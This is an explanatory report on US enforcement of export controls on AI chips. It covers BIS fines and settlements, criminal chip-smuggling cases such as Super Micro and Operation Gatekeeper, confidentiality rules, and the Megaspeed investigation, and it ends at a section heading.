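Unlike the Entity List and the other measures described so far, which restrict what a company can buy in future, fines and prison sentences punish past violations, and the government must bring a formal case to impose them. The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove that the violation was wilful. BIS can bring civil cases itself without proving wilfulness.

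### How a civil case works

Suppose BIS agents conclude that Birch, the Texas server builder in the invented example, sent servers to Cedar without the required licence. BIS's lawyers would normally start with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and opens negotiations. If Birch won't settle, BIS serves a formal charging letter. Birch then has 30 days to answer, and loses by default if it never does. If it answers, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, and the under secretary who runs BIS makes the final one.

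Few cases reach a judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security fined ten companies for export violations in fiscal 2025, and all ten settled.

Companies can be fined even if they didn't know they were breaking the rules. Coastal PVA Technology, a California company, sold brushes used in chip manufacturing to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which is on the Entity List. Coastal had no formal export compliance policies, and a senior executive told BIS that the company hadn't known the sales were illegal. BIS still fined it more than $1.5 million, according to the research company Kharon (2026).

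The maximum fine for each violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For chips, the limit is nearly always twice the value, because that is the greater amount for any transaction above about $187,000, and AI servers often cost more than that. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* describes an alleged smuggling attempt involving 750 servers that cost about $170 million, or $227,000 each.

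The flat amount matters more for cheap goods. Haas Automation, an American maker of machine tools, agreed to pay $1.5 million over 42 violations involving parts worth $29,254. The penalty was about 51 times their value but still far below the maximum.

### Applied Materials and the statutory maximum

In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay BIS about $252 million. The case concerned ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

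BIS told Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC, and put SMIC on the Entity List three months later. Applied Materials worried that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk. It began sending partly built implanters to its Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to China. The company's trade staff had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines, so they no longer counted as American. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR.

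The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) gives the value of the illegal shipments as about $126 million, so the maximum was:

2 × $126 million = $252 million

Had only the flat amount applied, the limit for the 54 alleged violations would have been about $20 million.

The published figures differ slightly. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) values the implanters sent from Korea to SMIC at $118.45 million, and twice that is only $237 million. The higher figure probably includes other goods, since BIS can't lawfully charge more than the maximum.

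Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer interviewed by Kharon, thought BIS had seen little reason for leniency and believed that large companies ignore small penalties. Even so, the fine was only about a quarter of the annual business Applied Materials had feared losing.

### What a company gains by reporting itself

A company that discovers its own violation can send BIS a voluntary self-disclosure. To get full credit, it generally has to do so before the government learns of the violation from somebody else. The table compares the fines in five cases with the value of the goods.

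| Company | Goods and buyer | Value of goods | Civil fine | Fine as a multiple of value | Reported itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 | No |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | No |
| Exyte | Factory equipment for SMIC | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 | Yes |
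| Bosch | Sensors and software for Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 | Yes |
| GlobalFoundries | Silicon wafers for a listed Chinese company | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 | Yes |

Cadence's fine exceeds twice the value of its goods because the limit applies to each of its 61 violations separately, and the limit for the smaller ones was probably the flat amount.

The companies that reported themselves paid far less, but the cases differed in other ways too. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied the university, while BIS found that Exyte's subsidiary hadn't realised that American rules covered sales inside China.

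The Justice Department offers a larger reward for self-reporting. Under a policy its National Security Division adopted in March 2026, a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can expect prosecutors not to charge it, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). Bosch avoided prosecution after reporting itself, but it had to give up some of its profits.

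These incentives suit a company whose main business is legal. If Birch found that one salesperson had ignored warnings about Cedar, it could save a lot of money by telling BIS. But Cedar's profits come from diversion, so it would have to admit that its whole business is illegal.

### What prosecutors have to prove

In a criminal case under ECRA, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. They don't normally have to prove that the defendant knew the exact regulation. The maximum for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

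Attempts to hide a shipment are often the best evidence of wilfulness. In the $170 million case, prosecutors allege that one defendant, Matthew Kelly, drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China. Another defendant, Stanley Yi Zheng, allegedly told him to remove the reference to China because it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly replied that he had already told other people, Zheng allegedly wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us".

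Prosecutors usually add other charges, such as smuggling or conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry lower maximum sentences. Actual sentences are lower still. Punishments for the ECRA convictions that BIS lists for fiscal 2025 range from probation, for sending accelerometers to Hong Kong, to 70 months in prison, for sending aircraft parts to Russia and laundering money. Lin Chen received four months for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company, a conviction under an older law.

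A company can't go to prison, so a court can only fine it, take its profits or put it on probation. Cadence received three years' probation and a criminal fine of $78.5 million.

### When does smuggling pay?

A simple model shows how often BIS would have to catch smugglers for fines to deter them. The numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose a smuggler buys each shipment of chips for $10 million and sells it in China for $15 million, a 50 percent markup. Each undetected shipment earns the smuggler $5 million. If BIS catches a shipment, the smuggler loses that profit and pays a fine of twice the chips' value, or $20 million. If BIS catches one shipment in five, the smuggler breaks even, because the profit from the other four equals the fine.

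More generally, let *m* be the markup and *p* the chance of getting caught. For each dollar spent on chips, the smuggler can expect to make:

(1 − *p*) × *m* − 2*p*

The average profit from smuggling falls to zero when *p* = *m* / (2 + *m*). If the chance of getting caught is any higher, smuggling loses money on average. The break-even chance is about 5 percent for a markup of 10 percent, 20 percent for a markup of 50 percent, and 33 percent if the price doubles. Export controls make chips scarcer in China, which tends to raise the markup, so effective controls also increase the reward for evading them.

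The model assumes that BIS imposes the maximum fine and that the smuggler pays it. A fine of half the value, as in the Bosch case, would raise the break-even chance for a 50 percent markup from 20 to 50 percent.

Collecting the fine is a bigger problem, because Cedar, the Malaysian reseller, has no property in the United States. BIS could win a case against it by default, but foreign courts don't generally collect another government's penalties, and Cedar's owners could empty its bank account and continue the business as Elm. If BIS could collect only a tenth of the maximum fine, it would have to catch 71 percent of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable at the same markup. If it could collect nothing, even a very high chance of detection wouldn't be enough. A shell company that has already passed its profit to its owners doesn't lose the profit either.

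Prison could deter a shell company's owners where fines don't, but only if they live in the United States or travel to a country that will arrest them. Seizing the chips before they are exported also works, because the company has usually already paid for them.

Delay weakens deterrence too. Cadence violated export controls between 2015 and 2020 and settled in July 2025. If a chip case took as long, the Chinese buyer would have had the chips for much of their useful life.

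Fines are therefore a much stronger threat to Birch than to Cedar. Birch has American bank accounts, a reputation and a legal business to protect. But fines don't always deter large companies. David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that companies too often treat them as "a mere cost of doing business". He has asked Congress to raise the flat maximum.

### The 17 defendants

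In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) announced that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling, but they didn't list the cases. The six cases in the table below are probably the ones they meant, because they have 17 defendants in total if one company counts as a defendant.

| Investigation | Defendants in November | What prosecutors allege | Status in early December 2026 |
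|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 3 | A Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers as a front for Chinese customers | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large. Prosecutors added a fourth defendant in December |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 4, including a company | Exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of chips | One man and his company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors charged two other men separately |
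| California company owner | 1 | More than $300 million of servers smuggled to China | Arrested around the start of October 2026 |
| Thailand orders | 3 | A $170 million order placed in a Thai company's name | Charged in March 2026. The sale never went through |
| ALX Solutions | 2 | Chips sent through Singapore and Malaysia | Charged in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 4 | Chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand | Charged in November 2025 |

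At least three of these defendants have pleaded guilty. The others are presumed innocent unless convicted.

### The Super Micro case

*United States v. Liaw* is by far the largest of the six cases. Its value, $2.5 billion, is about four times that of the Gatekeeper, California and Thailand cases combined.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the original allegations. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order servers and pose as the end user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

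The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the front company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have given a firm figure for the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. The total diverted could be much higher, but prosecutors haven't said that everything the company bought went there.

The defendants also allegedly deceived Super Micro's own compliance staff by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but didn't work, for a company audit in August 2025. They later reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors arrived, a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial number labels between boxes and servers, while surveillance cameras recorded them. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with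 the exporter's list might not have noticed that the servers were dummies.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The company, which isn't a defendant, said in August that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

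Liaw's trial was due to start in November. It will now start in March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers for customers including Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that the department is also investigating. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and the department says that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao and Chang are both at large, according to The Korea Times'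 *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), so for now the government can try only Liaw.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the other cases

In Operation Gatekeeper, the government caught Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a shell company, in the United States. Hsu founded the company, Hao Global, in Texas in 2014. According to the local news report *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*, from Covering Katy, it was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began ordering Nvidia chips from a vacant office suite. More than $50 million arrived by wire transfer from China.

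Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Much of this may never have left the country, since the company had paid its supplier only $53 million. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the company a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

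Hsu's guilty plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two men. Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who runs an IT company in Virginia, is accused of conspiring to break the export rules. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen who owns a technology company in New York, is accused of conspiring to smuggle goods. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes the charges against both men.

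In the Thailand case, the suppliers' checks seem to have stopped the sale. Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered the 750 servers in October 2023, certified that they weren't going to China, and paid more than $20 million in advance. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. The server supplier then asked why Zheng, whose company was based in China, was on the emails when nobody from the Thai buyer was. The chip manufacturer couldn't verify the end user, and the sale fell through. A second attempt in 2024, for 500 servers, also failed. Prosecutors can still bring conspiracy charges because a conspiracy doesn't have to succeed to be a crime.

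The newest of the six cases is the second largest. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers containing Nvidia components.

### Have penalties risen 18-fold?

BIS claims that export penalties, both civil and criminal, rose 18-fold, from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Those figures give an increase of about 20-fold, but the choice of 2024 for comparison is a larger problem than this discrepancy.

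In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. That fine was nearly three times the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS reports for 2025. The combined total for 2025 was at most 8 percent higher than the total for 2023. Yet in their November 2026 statement, the two departments described the change from 2024 to 2025 as "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration", although 2024 was only one of that administration's four years.

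Two cases account for most of the 2025 total:

| Part of the 2025 total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cadence: civil penalty | $95.3 million |
| Cadence: criminal fine | $78.5 million |
| Cadence: forfeitures | $45 million |
| Forfeiture in a helicopter fraud case | $70.2 million |
| Everything else | About $35 million |
| Total | About $324 million |

BIS doesn't publish this breakdown. The forfeitures from Cadence are inferred, because adding them to the criminal penalties BIS reports for fiscal 2025 gives the $216 million it reports for the calendar year. If that is right, everything outside the two cases in 2025 came to about twice the 2024 total. The comparison is unfair because it leaves out the largest cases in 2025 and keeps them in 2024, but it shows how much one or two settlements can change the result.

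The total also counts some money twice. The three Cadence amounts add up to $219 million, but the settlements cost the company about $140 million altogether. BIS suspended half of its $95.3 million civil penalty until Cadence paid the criminal one, but included the full amount in its total. The $95.3 million made up 88 percent of all civil penalties for the year.

BIS also reports the same $108 million in civil penalties for both calendar 2025 and fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. If it used the fiscal figure for both, it credited the Trump administration with about $4 million in fines from the last months of the Biden administration.

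Indictments are a better sign of how active BIS and prosecutors have been, because one huge case distorts them less. They rose about 45 percent, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. Civil fines have also been high in 2026. By the end of June, Applied Materials, Bosch and four smaller companies had agreed to pay more than $290 million, almost as much as Seagate's fine.

None of the 63 criminal convictions that BIS lists for fiscal 2025 involved AI chips, and neither did any of that year's ten civil fines. Of the convictions, 28 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition. The largest fines of 2025 and 2026 were for sales of design software, chipmaking machines and sensors by established companies, which can afford to pay them. The government has relied on prosecution against the alleged chip smugglers, and most of those cases are still open.

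## Why does Commerce rarely comment on investigations?

Commerce usually says nothing about a chip investigation until it leads to an indictment, a fine or a blacklisting. This is partly because ECRA makes licence applications and investigators' evidence confidential. But ECRA doesn't clearly forbid officials from confirming that an investigation exists, and they decline to do so mainly out of custom. Officials also leave some policies unexplained, such as the pause in new Entity List additions, although neither the law nor custom requires them to stay silent about these.

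### What the law keeps confidential

ECRA's confidentiality clause is 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), part of the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section. Commerce must withhold from the public any information that it receives in connection with a licence application, a reporting requirement or an enforcement activity. This includes:

- licence applications, the licences themselves and decisions about them;
- companies' requests for advice on how the rules apply to them, and BIS's answers;
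- "information or evidence obtained in the course of any investigation";
- information that governments exchange under international agreements.

In the invented example, Birch's licence application, its emails about Cedar and the visiting officer's notes on the missing servers would all be confidential.

The clause also limits the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The act exempts information that another statute protects, so a reporter who asked for Birch's application would normally be refused, even if nobody was investigating Birch. ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists a similar clause in an earlier export law among those that agencies have cited to refuse requests. ECRA's exemptions from administrative law don't cover the Freedom of Information Act, so the reporter could still sue, and a court would decide whether the clause covers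 the record.

The Secretary of Commerce can release protected information if the secretary determines that doing so is in the national interest. The clause that allows this doesn't define the national interest or require the secretary to give reasons.

It is less clear whether the clause covers the mere fact that BIS has opened an investigation. BIS doesn't obtain that fact from anyone, because opening an investigation is its own decision, but a court might still treat it as information connected with enforcement. The clause gives BIS no basis for withholding its staffing numbers or its reasons for changing a rule.

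Other agencies can see the information too. ECRA requires officials to share relevant evidence with the agencies that enforce the controls, unless this would expose intelligence or law enforcement sources and methods. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* similarly found that an older law's confidentiality clause restricted disclosure to the public, not to other federal agencies. Confidentiality is therefore a weak justification for BIS not telling the FBI what it knows.

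A separate federal regulation, *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, allows the government to use export filings only for official purposes, so a researcher can't look up how many servers Birch sent to Cedar.

Even BIS's critics support some of this secrecy. In February 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Commerce not to give Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency access to confidential business data, including licence applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Seeks to Block DOGE Access to Commerce Trade Secrets, Export Licenses* (2025).

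### Custom and choice

Commerce and Justice say they usually stay silent about open cases, but they made an exception for Megaspeed, the Singaporean data centre company. In a joint statement about the company that the Department of Justice (2026) published in November, they wrote, "We don't typically comment on ongoing investigations."

The need to protect suspects and witnesses doesn't explain Commerce's silence about policy. BIS gave no public reason for going months without adding companies to the Entity List, or for extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, though it could explain both without revealing any evidence. In June 2026, when Warren and another senator criticised the confusion over sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, Commerce didn't immediately answer the South China Morning Post's request for comment. The newspaper may simply have published before the department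 had an answer.

BIS does explain many of its rules, often at length, when it publishes them. ECRA also requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain the reasons. But this requirement doesn't apply to a decision to leave a company off a list, because that decision doesn't change the regulations.

### Why investigators keep quiet

If Cedar learned that BIS agents were studying its purchases, it could delete emails, warn Dogwood and move the 40 servers it still had. It could also prepare dummy servers for an inspection, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Publicity can expose a source too. If only three people at a freight company knew about a shipment, a press release describing it might reveal which of them reported it.

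Secrecy also protects companies that did nothing wrong. Some of the leads BIS follows turn up no violation, and a cloud company that it publicly named as a suspect could lose its suppliers and lenders within days. The company might then wait years for an outcome, or never get one, without the chance an indicted company has to read the allegations and answer them in court.

BIS also relies on foreign governments. Police in Singapore might share less with American agents if they expected the information to appear in the news. But BIS can keep an investigation confidential from the public and still inform its partners. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's government has complained that it received "limited information or assistance" after asking for American help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the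 Justice Department* (2026).

Some of these reasons matter less once the suspect knows about the investigation. After BIS agents interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, Commerce could no longer hide its interest from the company, but staying silent could still protect witnesses and conceal how much the agents had learned.

### What silence costs

Other sellers may continue to supply a suspect. BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025 but didn't put it on the Entity List until November 2026, so for about 17 months a seller that checked the list wouldn't have found it. The two departments say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but they didn't announce this until November 2026. Press reports could have warned a careful seller sooner.

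BIS's private letters to sellers reduce this problem, but only for the sellers that receive them. They also create a new one, because what BIS tells one company privately can give it an advantage over its competitors. In a July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted, Warren asked for everything BIS had told individual companies during the year of confusion over sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

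The letters don't help outsiders judge whether BIS is doing its job. In October 2025 Republican Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce asking it to investigate Megaspeed (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024. Cotton may have known more than he wrote, since he mentioned a press report that American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. But an ordinary reader of the letter would have concluded that nobody had started an investigation.

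The same problem makes an active case look like an abandoned one. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Commerce's inquiry had stopped. Commerce and Justice say that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation. For more than a year, the public had no official information showing whether the case was active or abandoned.

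Silence can also weaken deterrence, because smugglers have to estimate their chance of getting caught from the cases that become public. In the earlier example, a smuggler makes $5 million on a $10 million shipment, or loses $20 million if BIS catches it. Suppose BIS catches one shipment in four, but the smuggler has heard of few cases and thinks it catches one in ten. The smuggler then expects to make an average of $2.5 million per shipment, when the true average is a loss of $1.25 million. Private letters barely help correct this estimate, since most smugglers never see them.

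Secrecy may discourage some smugglers too. BIS can set up companies for undercover work, so a smuggler can't be sure that a friendly supplier is real. But BIS could get the benefit of publicity without revealing open cases if it published more about the cases it has finished, including how many involved AI chips.

### What becomes public, and when

| Action | When the public learns of it | What usually stays private |
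|---|---|---|
| Letter to a company or its suppliers | Usually never | The letter and the suspicions behind it |
| End-use check | Usually only as part of an annual total | The customer's name and the rating |
| Temporary denial order | When BIS issues it | Most of the investigators' file |
| Entity List addition | When BIS publishes the rule | The full evidence and each department's vote |
| Civil charge | When BIS files a formal charging letter | The proposed letter, while the two sides negotiate |
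| Civil settlement | When BIS issues the order | The negotiations |
| Criminal charge | When a court unseals it | Grand jury evidence that prosecutors don't use in court |
| Annual totals | By 31 December, for the year that ended in September | Most details of individual cases |
| Inspector general's audit | When the auditors publish it | Whatever they redact |

Since a rule change in June 2022, BIS has published formal charging letters when it files them. Before that, it published them only after the case was over. But most companies settle before BIS files a formal charge, so the public usually learns of the allegations and the fine on the same day.

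ECRA requires the annual report of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to summarise enforcement actions, end-use monitoring and the licences it approved for "proscribed persons". The report is often the only official source for how many checks or seizures took place. But the one for fiscal 2024 seems to be missing. Warren asked BIS for it in a letter dated 29 July 2026, almost 19 months after it was due (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The deadline fell three weeks before Joe Biden left office, so if BIS never submitted the report, both administrations are responsible. Without it, BIS's claim that penalties have risen 18-fold since 2024 is harder to check.

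Audits give more detail but arrive late. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General sent BIS a draft of its audit of checks in China and Hong Kong. It released the final version in June, with redactions of details that BIS considered sensitive. By then, the oldest checks the audit covered were more than six years old.

### What does "no comment" mean?

A refusal to comment is not evidence for or against an investigation. Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that BIS is investigating Cedar. If BIS would refuse to comment whether or not it was investigating, its refusal should leave the reporter's estimate at 30 percent.

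Refusing to comment works only if BIS does it consistently. If BIS routinely denied investigating companies when it wasn't, reporters would learn to treat a refusal to comment as confirmation. BIS therefore has to stay silent about those companies too, even when a short denial would help them.

A general defence of the department's conduct isn't much more informative than no comment. When the Times asked about Megaspeed in November, a Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker. A spokesperson could say that about a case that was active, closed or handed to another agency.

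### How Congress can get confidential information

The confidentiality clause gives BIS no grounds for withholding information from Congress. Commerce must make information it obtained under the export rules available to any committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" whose chairman or ranking minority member asks for it. A committee's minority usually can't force an agency to hand over documents, but here its senior member can make the request without a vote.

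Committee members who receive information that a company submitted in confidence may disclose it only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee appears to have used this power to release chip licensing records in November 2026.

Warren, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used the clause in July 2026. Her letter to Kessler about the foundry rule was dated 17 July, and the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced it on 23 July. She gave him until 7 August to provide:

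- BIS's letters, opinions and other written messages to companies about which licences they needed;
- licence applications and decisions on chips covered by the foundry rule;
- foundries' quarterly reports and the forms they use to vet chip designers;
- drafts of BIS's June guidance, and any assessment of how dropping the AI Diffusion Rule had affected the foundry rule.

Warren has the strongest right to the applications, reports and vetting forms, because companies submit them to BIS. BIS wrote the drafts itself and could argue that it didn't "obtain" them. It couldn't cite the confidentiality clause to withhold the drafts from her, but it could look for another reason, such as the president's claimed right to keep internal advice private.

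It isn't publicly known whether BIS answered. A reply containing licence records would be confidential, so Warren could have received one that she wasn't free to publish. In November she and Democratic Senator Chris Coons wrote to Commerce, the State Department and the White House, asking them to preserve their records on chip exports, including licensing decisions and investigations (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter suggests that the senators still wanted documents they didn't have, but it covered much more than the July one.

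Warren had used the same power in December 2025, when she and Congressman Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded records about the decision to allow H200 sales to China (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They set a deadline of 12 January 2026 and asked for a briefing before BIS approved any H200 licence. By July, Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, so it shares some protected information.

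The clause has no deadline and no penalty for ignoring a request. Before the Senate confirmed him, Kessler was asked in writing to commit to "timely and comprehensive" responses. He replied only that he would comply with the law's requirements.

If Commerce doesn't cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, but the minority usually needs the majority's help to do so. On 1 December 2026 Republican Senator John Kennedy said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was refusing to testify before the Banking Committee about Nvidia's chips and China (Zimmermann, 2026, *Lutnick refusing to testify before Senate banking committee*). The committee subpoenaed Lutnick two days later, and he agreed to appear at a public hearing on 17 December (Carter, 2026, *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick*).

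Warren may soon need less help because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. She will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026).

Other members have asked for briefings or documents. In August the House Select Committee on China requested a staff briefing that would cover investigations into chip diversion. After the Megaspeed reports, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Commerce and Nvidia for briefings by 2 December (the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). Meeks and another House Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, requested documents and written answers from Lutnick by 1 December (EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed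 Export Probe*, 2026).

Congress may find it harder to get information once the Justice Department takes over a case. The clause covers what officials obtained under the export rules, so Congress should still be able to get BIS's own file. It doesn't mention evidence that prosecutors gather through a grand jury, which is subject to separate secrecy rules.

### The exception for Megaspeed

When the Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Commerce had halted its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia intervened, the Justice Department declined to discuss a continuing investigation. A week later, the two departments said in their joint statement that it was "in the public interest to provide the facts and address inaccurate information" in press reports.

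The departments confirmed the investigation, gave a short chronology, and named both the company and the executive whom agents had interviewed. They didn't identify the inaccurate information. They also left out:

- the reported contacts between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Commerce officials, which had prompted much of the criticism;
- the date on which Justice took over, and its reasons for doing so;
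- what officials found when they visited Megaspeed;
- whether Commerce had paused its own work.

Commerce has legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. Describing what the inspectors found could damage a criminal case, for example, but it is harder to see how giving the date of the transfer would.

Teter has since told lawmakers that American authorities sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). The departments had mentioned only a request in May 2025.

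They also used the statement to praise themselves, crediting the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick and including the claim about an 18-fold rise in penalties.

The legal basis for the disclosure isn't clear. If any of the details came from protected evidence, Lutnick had to determine that releasing them was in the national interest. The departments cited the "public interest" but didn't mention such a determination. Lutnick may have made one privately, since the clause doesn't require him to announce it. But that would have let him choose which facts to release about an investigation his own department was accused of mishandling.

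## What happened in the Megaspeed investigation?

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud computing company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating it in 2024, inspected it in June 2025 and put it on the Entity List in November 2026. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation, but by early December it had not announced charges against Megaspeed or any of its executives. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

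Most of what the public knows about the case came out because of a scandal at Nvidia. In autumn 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who isn't related to him. According to press reports, American officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Jensen Huang says he didn't think she was a spy. The relationship led reporters and Congress to ask how Commerce had handled Megaspeed, though it isn't evidence that chips went to China.

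### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a November 2026 letter from Senators Warren and Coons (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Senator Cotton wrote in an October 2025 letter that the purchases came to nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales in the previous year (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Both letters relied on reporting by The New York Times, and BIS has not published its own figure.

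The Information reported a larger figure. It said that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years (relayed by Rogelberg (2026) in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Megaspeed can't have shipped more chips than it obtained, so the two figures must measure different things. The larger one might include chips bought from server makers or be based on a higher resale price.

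Investigators also have to establish who owns Megaspeed. Cotton described it as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still in China when Megaspeed bought the chips, the sales needed licences under the headquarters rule, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If the spin-off was genuine, the sales were probably legal, and to prove a violation BIS would have to show that somebody moved the chips or lied about them.

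### From the first suspicions to the inspection

In their joint statement of 16 November 2026, Commerce and the Department of Justice said Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. They didn't describe the activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect" sales to Megaspeed. The word "indirect" matters because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, so its invoices might not show who received them.

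Megaspeed seems to have kept buying chips while BIS investigated. If it spread its $4.8 billion of purchases evenly over the year to June 2025, it bought about $400 million of chips a month, or roughly $2 billion in the first five months of 2025. Its actual purchases were probably less even. BIS may have wanted to collect more evidence before alerting anyone, but it could have stopped Nvidia's sales sooner with an "is informed" letter. The joint statement doesn't mention such a letter.

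In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In his letter, Cotton instead attributes the end of the sales to Megaspeed, which he says stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling that summer. Both could be true, since Megaspeed may have stopped ordering under pressure at about the time Nvidia cut it off.

The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The two departments haven't said what the agents found. Cotton, summarising the Times, wrote that American officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, and that the few employees at Megaspeed's near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore rarely saw its executives.

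The boxed chips are ambiguous evidence. They were in Malaysia, so nobody had yet diverted them to China. But a cloud company earns nothing from chips in boxes, and a smuggler would have a reason to leave them packed. They might also have been in boxes because the data centre was waiting for electricity or building work.

### The email from Nvidia's lawyer

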